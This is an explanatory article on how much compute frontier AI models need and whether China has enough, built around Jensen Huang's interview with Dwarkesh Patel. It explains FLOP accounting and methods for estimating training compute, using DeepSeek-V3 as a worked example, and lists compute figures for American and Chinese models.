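# How much compute frontier AI models need, and how much of it China has

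## What is the claim that China has enough compute?

Compute is the computing power that companies and laboratories use to build and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the best of them to China since October 2022. How much compute China has all the same, and whether it is enough to build models as capable as the leading American ones, is hard to establish from outside, and well-informed people disagree about it. On 15 April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, put the question to the chief executive of Nvidia, the world's leading supplier of AI chips. (Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).)

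Patel began with Claude Mythos, a model that the American developer Anthropic had announced a few days earlier and was withholding from the public. Patel said Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD, a security-focused system, for 27 years. He asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese companies and the Chinese government had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount and type of capacity, and that both were "abundantly available in China".

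Huang was arguing against restrictions on Nvidia's exports. His reasoning was that if China has the compute anyway, keeping Nvidia out mainly hands the Chinese market to Huawei, the Chinese maker of the rival Ascend chips. Nvidia has money at stake, since it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026 before it stopped the shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

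### Five claims to test

Over the next half-hour or so Huang gave his reasons. They amount to five separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. *Mythos took a modest amount of compute.* Huang gave no number, so testing this needs an outside estimate of the training run.
2. *The chips were ordinary.* Chinese factories make their AI chips on a "7 nm" process, a label for a generation of manufacturing (smaller numbers are newer and pack transistors more densely). Huang called 7 nm chips "essentially Hopper", after the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200, and added that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper.
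3. *China has plenty of them.* Huang's evidence was that Huawei had just had the largest year in its history. Asked how many chips it had shipped, he answered "Millions", which he called "way more than Anthropic has".
4. *Cheap energy makes up for weak chips.* AI work splits well across many processors, so a country with power to spare can link four or ten times as many. Huang said that China had fully powered data centres standing empty.
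5. *China has already passed the threshold for dangerous capability.* In Huang's words, "they've already reached that threshold and beyond".

The energy argument works only if China can get chips in quantity, because cheap power can make up for inefficient chips but not for missing ones. Patel observed that a country with idle power gains compute from every chip it adds, and he doubted that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce enough processors or that China had enough fast memory to go with them. Huang answered that China had plenty of both. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a commentary that favours tighter controls on chipmaking tools, says Huang exaggerated most about Chinese factory capacity. Huang later pointed to another source of supply, telling a Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according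 to L.A. Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026).

One problem with the claim about ordinary chips is that Nvidia has released a newer generation than Hopper, called Blackwell. Huang told Patel that Blackwell was 50 times better, although its transistors had improved by only about 75%. His point was that design matters more than the manufacturing process, which is a reason to expect good chips from Chinese designers even at 7 nm. But it also implies that a company with Hopper-class chips is far behind one with Blackwells, at least on the measure Huang had in mind. Earlier in the interview he had used the figure for energy efficiency, so it does not carry over directly to training speed. Huang also did not say that Anthropic had trained Mythos on Hopper, and Patel had remarked earlier that Anthropic trained its Claude models on Google's TPU chips.

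Patel's main objection was to the last claim. "The idea is not that there is some key threshold of compute," he said; any additional compute helps. He granted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but worried about who would get there first and how widely they could use it. Anthropic had reached that level before any Chinese developer, and could give American companies a month or so to repair their software before a wider release. A million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand, and how many can run depends on the available compute. Compute also makes researchers more productive, so a country with many good researchers gains more from each extra chip. ChinaTalk sides with Patel and adds that inventing better algorithms, which Huang had offered as China's way around its chip shortage, itself takes compute.

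Huang objected that the same reasoning would apply to microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. He accused Patel of arguing from extremes, as if China having any compute at all would mean losing everything. But he never gave a figure for the threshold, and without one, no count of Chinese chips can show that China has crossed it. In July 2026, he also argued in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* that Anthropic should offer Mythos to everyone because open models, which anyone can download, are available anyway.

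In the same interview with Patel, Huang said that the United States has "100x more" compute than anywhere else. That figure looks too high. Patel cited estimates that China has about a tenth of the American total, and the research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Still, the remark shows that Huang was claiming only that China has enough compute, not that it has as much as the United States.

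### Chips, operations and memory

Training a model consists largely of repeatedly multiplying very large tables of numbers. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many of these multiplications at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the main AI chips. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese examples. Each combines a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic with fast memory beside it.

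A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total work in a computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. People often confuse the two because they look so similar in print. For example, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) gives training compute in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations), while a chip's data sheet gives its speed in petaFLOP per second.

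Nvidia's H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s would have a peak speed of about 198 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little under six days. No cluster sustains its peak speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, defines utilisation as the speed a run achieves divided by the peak speed of all its chips. Training runs typically reach 30 to 50% utilisation, so this one would take about 12 to 20 days. With half as many chips, it would take about twice as long. Whether a country has "enough" chips for a run therefore depends on how long the developer is prepared to wait.

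The H100's speed is given for 8-bit operations. Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but halving the bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, so the H100 performs only about half as many 16-bit operations per second. Comparing one chip's 8-bit speed with another's 16-bit speed therefore introduces an error of about a factor of two.

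To add up different kinds of chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed because leading developers now train and run models widely in that format. It calls H100e an imperfect proxy because the unit is based on chips' specifications on paper.

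The main things the H100e unit leaves out are memory and networking. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a set of memory chips, stacked beside the processor, that hold the numbers it is about to multiply. If the memory delivers them too slowly, the processor sits idle, however high its rated speed. Patel raised this problem when Huang said that China had plenty of HBM2, an older generation, and guessed that the newest memory might be almost ten times as fast. Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company and can use the interconnect, the links between chips, to make many of them work on one job. How useful an H100e total is depends on how far many weak chips can replace fewer strong ones, which is only partly known. Chipmakers also need HBM to make AI chips, so a shortage limits how many a country can produce as well as how well they run.

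A chip count can be a stock, which is what somebody holds at a given date, or a flow, which is what they add over a period, and the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The flow, measured as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so any stock figure goes out of date within months and most of the world's compute is less than two years old. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, which may be some time before anyone installs them.

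Huang's "millions" may refer to Huawei's shipments in a single year, since he had just mentioned its record year, or to everything Huawei has ever shipped. He compared that number with what Anthropic "has", which is a stock. He was also comparing a supplier's output, spread over all its customers, with the holdings of a single developer, and he did not convert the two to a common unit. "Has" is also ambiguous, because developers rent many of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a company uses from the compute it owns for this reason.

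Finally, developers use the same chips for training, inference and research. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model. Each answer takes a little compute, so the total grows with the number of users or of copies at work. Running Patel's million hackers would be inference. Research means trying out ideas before committing to the final training run, which produces the model that the developer releases. A chip being used for one of these jobs is not available for the others.

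### Three meanings of "enough"

Huang and Patel disagreed partly because they meant different things by "enough". In the narrowest sense, China has enough compute if someone there could gather enough chips in one linked system, for long enough, to train a model of Mythos's size. Judging this requires estimates of the FLOP needed for the run and of the largest cluster a Chinese developer could assemble, adjusted for utilisation and the quality of the links. China's total compute matters less because a single run can't use chips scattered among hundreds of owners. Patel conceded that China could train such a model, at least at some later date.

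A competitive developer needs much more compute than a single training run uses. It also has to run experiments beforehand and serve customers afterwards while starting on the next model, and several Chinese companies are trying to do all this from the same limited supply. The companies' own complaints are evidence of a shortage. Patel cited remarks by the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the leaders of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, that a lack of compute is holding them back. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that in November 2026, after Washington tightened its rules on chips and overseas data centres, Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Companies have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, to their governments and others. But a developer could face this kind of shortage and still have enough compute for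 one large run.

Parity with the United States means that China's total compute matches the American total, and nobody in the interview claimed that China had reached it. It is also the hardest of the three to reach, because the American total keeps growing. The flow of new compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year worldwide, so a country has to increase what it buys or makes at the same rate just to keep its share of the new chips.

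## How is a model's training compute estimated from outside?

Whether a Chinese developer could train a model of Mythos's size depends first on how many FLOP the training run takes, but the developers of leading models often don't publish that figure. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models and estimates the missing figures. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes the data and labels each figure by its method. Some developers report their training compute. For the others, Epoch AI counts operations from the model's size and training data, calculates the compute from the chips used and the hours they ran, or estimates it from the money spent or the model's test scores.

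DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a convenient model for trying these methods because DeepSeek published its size, the amount of training text and the chip-hours. Its training run was small by today's standards, but the published figures let readers compare the methods' results.

### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model first makes a forward pass, running the token through its parameters to produce a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token, which gives the formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*:

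training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs the same text through the model several times, each repetition counts again.

The formula needs one change for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that splits parts of the network into many "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no work on that token, so only the active parameters count. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The calculation is therefore:

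6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting in all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times too much.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a more detailed count of about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the shortcut. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the detailed count comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Part of the difference is probably computation that grows with the length of the text being processed, which the shortcut leaves out. An independent check in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for how training compute scales and got 2.9 × 10²⁴. The highest of the three totals is less than 30% above the lowest, which is close agreement for this field.

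The estimate is only as reliable as its inputs. For one version of GLM-4, a Chinese model, Epoch AI estimated 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the developer's phrase "ten trillions of tokens" and a parameter count of 200 billion, which was someone else's unsourced guess. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives the same figure for another version of GLM-4 and marks it as "high-precision".

Guessing the number of training tokens is no more reliable. Under one rule of thumb, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* applies this rule to all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the true figure. Applying it to only the active parameters would give 0.74 trillion, which is 20 times too low.

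### Chips and hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × training utilisation

One of Epoch AI's worked examples is ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image model. OpenAI said training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplied this by 86,400 seconds a day, a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI disclosed only the chip-days and the type of chip, so Epoch AI had to assume the utilisation and the number format. It assumed 16-bit numbers because a major company was training the model in 2020. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since hardware estimates usually involve guesses like these.

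The evidence for the usual utilisation range of 30 to 50% is thin. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models, and these showed a slight upward trend, by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia designed to get around the original American restrictions of October 2022, according to Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang in an article for ChinaTalk. It has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. The technical report gives 2.664 million H800-hours for the main stage of training (pre-training), 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the final adjustments known as post-training, or 2.788 million in all. At 16-bit numbers the peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second, so:

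2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At that speed, the chips could have done at most about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The operation count gave 3.3 × 10²⁴, so utilisation was about 33%. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30 to 50% utilisation would have estimated 3.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁴, which includes both the shortcut's result and DeepSeek's detailed count.

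Zhao and colleagues measured a utilisation of 38.9% while the cluster was training V3. The 33% estimate is lower because it uses different inputs, so both figures can be correct. The chip-hours above include the two later stages, while the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training. Leaving those stages out raises the estimate to about 35%, and using 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion raises it again, to 39%. Zhao and colleagues also report a measurement of 43.7%, which counts some arithmetic in the model's attention step (where it relates each token to the others) that a language model doesn't strictly need.

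Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training on H800s because of the chips' slower memory and links. DeepSeek's own measurement is above that range, possibly because its engineers were unusually good at keeping the chips busy. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes, Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation because the model spends most of that time generating answers. The figure is unsettled, since their main text gives 5 to 20% and their appendix 1 to 10%.

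### The number format can double the answer

The calculations so far used the H800's 16-bit speed. But DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic, so there is a case for using the 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. This halves the calculated utilisation to about 17%. The cluster may also have used the slower PCIe version of the H800, which has an 8-bit peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI assumed this version in one analysis and got a utilisation of around 23% for the 55 days of pre-training. The table's figure for that card is slightly lower because it uses the full 2.788 million GPU-hours.

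| Peak speed assumed for the H800 | Most FLOP possible in 2.788 million hours | Utilisation implied by 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimate if utilisation is 30–50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit: 989 trillion per second | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.0–5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit, PCIe card: 1,513 trillion per second | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 22% | 4.6–7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit: 1,979 trillion per second | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 6.0–9.9 × 10²⁴ |

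As the last column shows, an outsider who applied the usual 30 to 50% utilisation to the higher 8-bit peak speed would have concluded that V3 took at least 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the true figure. A utilisation figure is meaningful only if the reader knows which peak speed it refers to, and DeepSeek's 38.9% is a share of the 16-bit peak.

Training compute can be harder to estimate for older models. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that its developers trained for a week on one V100. They did not state the number format or whether they had used the chip's specialised circuits, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the estimate.

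The operation count doesn't have this problem, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation as one FLOP, just like a 16-bit or 32-bit one. The European Commission uses the same convention. But under this convention, two models with equal FLOP totals may have needed quite different amounts of chip time.

### Working back from the money

Sometimes the only public number is a cost. Dividing it by the price of an hour's use of a chip gives chip-hours, and the hardware formula does the rest:

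training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × training utilisation

DeepSeek calculated its widely quoted $5.576 million for V3 by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure is not an independent check on the chip-hours. Someone who had seen only the dollar figure would have needed to guess the price. Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour would give 1.9 to 3.7 million chip-hours, or 2.0 to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after adding the usual uncertainty about utilisation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* used formulas to estimate 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's count, but put the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumed cheaper compute.

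Developers' remarks about cost are often vaguer than DeepSeek's. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. It is also often unclear whether a quoted cost covers only the final training run or earlier experiments too. If it includes the experiments, the method overestimates the final run's compute.

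### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. With several benchmarks, it takes the median of the estimates. Epoch AI calls this imputation. The method is weak for models that score close to the maximum, because the curve flattens there and a small difference in score corresponds to a very large difference in compute.

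Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute was already known. It left those models out when fitting the curves, then compared the resulting estimates with the known values. In one round it left out the whole Llama 3 family, from the American company Meta.

| Model held out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
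| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The test was small, and Epoch AI itself calls the estimates fairly speculative. The errors don't look entirely random, since the estimates for all three Chinese models in the test were too high, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 had the largest error of any model.

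One likely reason is that imputation assumes the developer gets about as much performance out of each FLOP as the developers behind the curve did. Epoch AI tries to allow for this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but a developer can be more efficient still. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI argues that "compute-poor" developers, many of them Chinese, have learned to get more out of the compute they have. A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and so reach the same performance with less compute of its own. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. In all these cases imputation gives too high a figure, so it tends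 to exaggerate how much compute Chinese developers have used.

The method is even less reliable for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores depend partly on compute they use while answering, which is not training compute, so Epoch AI did not apply the method to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Developers also train these models with new post-training techniques. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance to about a tenth. In its illustration, a model that would once have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could reach the same level with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI describes this estimate as rough and says it varies by benchmark. If it is roughly right,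 estimating a reasoning model's compute from a curve fitted to older models would give a figure about ten times too high.

Reasoning models complicate the other methods too. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so estimators could safely ignore post-training. They no longer can, and developers seldom disclose how much text a model generated during post-training. If a large model generates the training text for a smaller one, it also isn't obvious whether the larger model's training compute belongs in the smaller one's total.

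### How wide the error bands are

Epoch AI labels its estimates for each model with one of three confidence levels. It is 90% confident that a "Confident" figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. The label describes the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and training data size.

According to Our World in Data, an estimate is rated Confident if, for example, a developer states in a technical paper that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At 16-bit speed and 30 to 50% utilisation, that training run would use 3.5 to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the number of chips comes from a detailed leak or from an engineer talking on a podcast, the estimate is only Likely. An estimate based on other models of similar ability is Speculative.

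Speculative estimates have the widest band. A Speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP covers a range from about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, to about 3 × 10²⁷. Such an estimate is too imprecise to show whether a given cluster could have done the run in three months, since the run might have taken anywhere from a few days to several years.

### What developers have reason to report

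Most of these estimates start from something a developer has chosen to disclose, and developers have an interest in the result. European law gives them one reason to report a low figure. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", which brings extra obligations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers calculate compute with either the operation count or the hardware formula, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

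The total also depends on what is counted. The European Commission wants developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they discarded, but not failed experiments or the training of a model they distilled from. A developer close to the threshold therefore has some room to choose its assumptions, although the Commission's power to impose fines since August 2026 is a reason to keep those assumptions reasonable. A developer whose model is well above 10²⁵ would gain nothing by understating the figure. American developers probably withhold their figures mainly to protect commercial secrets, though they may also like investors to know that their runs are large.

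Chinese developers that hold chips American rules bar from China have a different reason to underreport their compute or not disclose their hardware. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Two months later, Reuters's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) cited a senior Trump administration official who made a similar claim. The official said the United States expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used the chips, but would not say how the government got its information.

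Low figures are also good publicity. The V3 report emphasizes how economical the training was, and Heim and Sihao Huang think DeepSeek timed the release of its next model, R1, to shake American confidence during President Trump's inauguration. They still find the reported costs believable, given how quickly training has been getting cheaper.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders must rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens and chip-hours. Those two figures are consistent with each other. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or about 2.67 million H800-hours, almost exactly the reported figure for pre-training. But DeepSeek supplied all of these numbers, so they would also agree if it had understated the tokens and the hours in the same proportion.

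## How much compute have frontier models used?

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which was small for a frontier model even when DeepSeek released it in December 2024. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about six times as much. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 140 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

Most of the figures in the table below come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which covers releases up to the middle of 2025. "High-precision" means roughly that Epoch AI could work from a model's size and training text, or from well-documented hardware. "Low-precision" means that it relied on test scores, a quoted cost or partial details. The figures for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 were calculated by applying the operation count to numbers that the developers published. Alibaba reported 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3,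 and Moonshot AI reported 32 billion and 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American** | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision; hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision; size and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision; test scores |
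| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision; hardware, duration and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative; comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest run known to Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | Statement from Anthropic |
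| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | no official figure | Outside guesses of around 10²⁷ |
| **Chinese** | | | |
| GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision; test scores |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Size and tokens |
| Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | High-precision; size and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Size and tokens |
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | High-precision; size and tokens |
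| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Size and tokens |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Size and tokens |

Four of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are Chinese. GLM-4-Plus has the highest figure of the four, but that estimate is based on test scores, a method that tends to overstate Chinese developers' compute. The estimate for Doubao-pro, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, is a better-supported maximum for Chinese models, and Grok 3 used about 18 times as much compute. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have published enough detail to count their models' compute directly, and all of their models in the table fall below 10²⁵. These counts cover only pre-training, so the true totals are somewhat higher. Epoch AI also names 22 other models that it could not confidently place above or below 10²⁵.

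The GPT-4 figure depends on leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the data suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. An A100 has a peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so at 30 to 50% utilisation the run would have used between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is near the bottom of that range.

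The GPT-4.5 figure is less certain. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ from test scores, but on the same list it groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model of comparable scale. Grok 3's figure is seven times higher. Test scores would underestimate the compute of a large model that had little of the newer post-training.

### Growth of about fivefold a year

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate it doubles roughly every five months. In the table, Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, which is slightly slower growth of 3.9-fold a year. With so few models in the table, this figure depends a good deal on which two are compared.

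Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, using faster chips and training for longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI breakdown for frontier models since 2018, in which the number of chips grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Together, these multiply to about 3.6-fold a year. This is less than the headline rate, probably because the breakdown covers a different period and set of models.

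Longer runs can't keep adding to the growth in training compute for much longer. In a later estimate from 38 models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. On current trends, the leading runs would reach this limit in about May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

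### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

The compute used for the largest runs has grown unevenly. Transformer reports that earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern. Instead, OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI did not have enough chips. He estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would need at least 200,000, and likely more. He said using around half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them to serve its users and run experiments.

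Another reason was that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. GPT-4.5 had disappointed, and You believes OpenAI thought it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning on top of an existing model was producing large gains. Figures published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compare models' pretraining loss with their scores on a capability index. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The index, which Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's, combines scores on many benchmarks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the figures, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, and o3's is barely lower at 0.902, but their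 index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

o3 overtook GPT-4.5 with a base model no better than GPT-4o's. OpenAI could have tried to make GPT-5 stronger by scaling up post-training much further, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time and compute, and that market pressure discouraged OpenAI from waiting. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more compute overall to develop GPT-5, including experiments.

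Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published no figure, but in November 2026 it released its pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads them as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. Better data or algorithms can lower the loss, as can more compute, so the losses don't show how much larger the training runs became. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the pattern is partly an artefact of how the losses were measured, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

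### Why fewer figures are public

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute in March 2023, citing competition and safety, and its main American rivals have mostly done the same. On Epoch AI's list, no model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has a high-precision estimate. Eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no estimate. Several of these are reasoning models, whose compute can't be estimated from test scores. As reasoning models became more common, outsiders lost this way of estimating compute at about the same time as they lost access to the developers' own figures.

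Developers have become less open about training compute mostly at the frontier. Smaller developers and university groups still often publish how they trained their models. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023 had a known or estimated training compute, and the number of models with such a figure has grown faster than the total since 2010.

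When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss curve, he acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A rival who knows both the compute and the loss can work out how efficient OpenAI's methods are, which is probably more useful than either number alone. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve, so the labs resumed some disclosure in late 2026, though more of loss than of compute.

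### Less compute for the same ability

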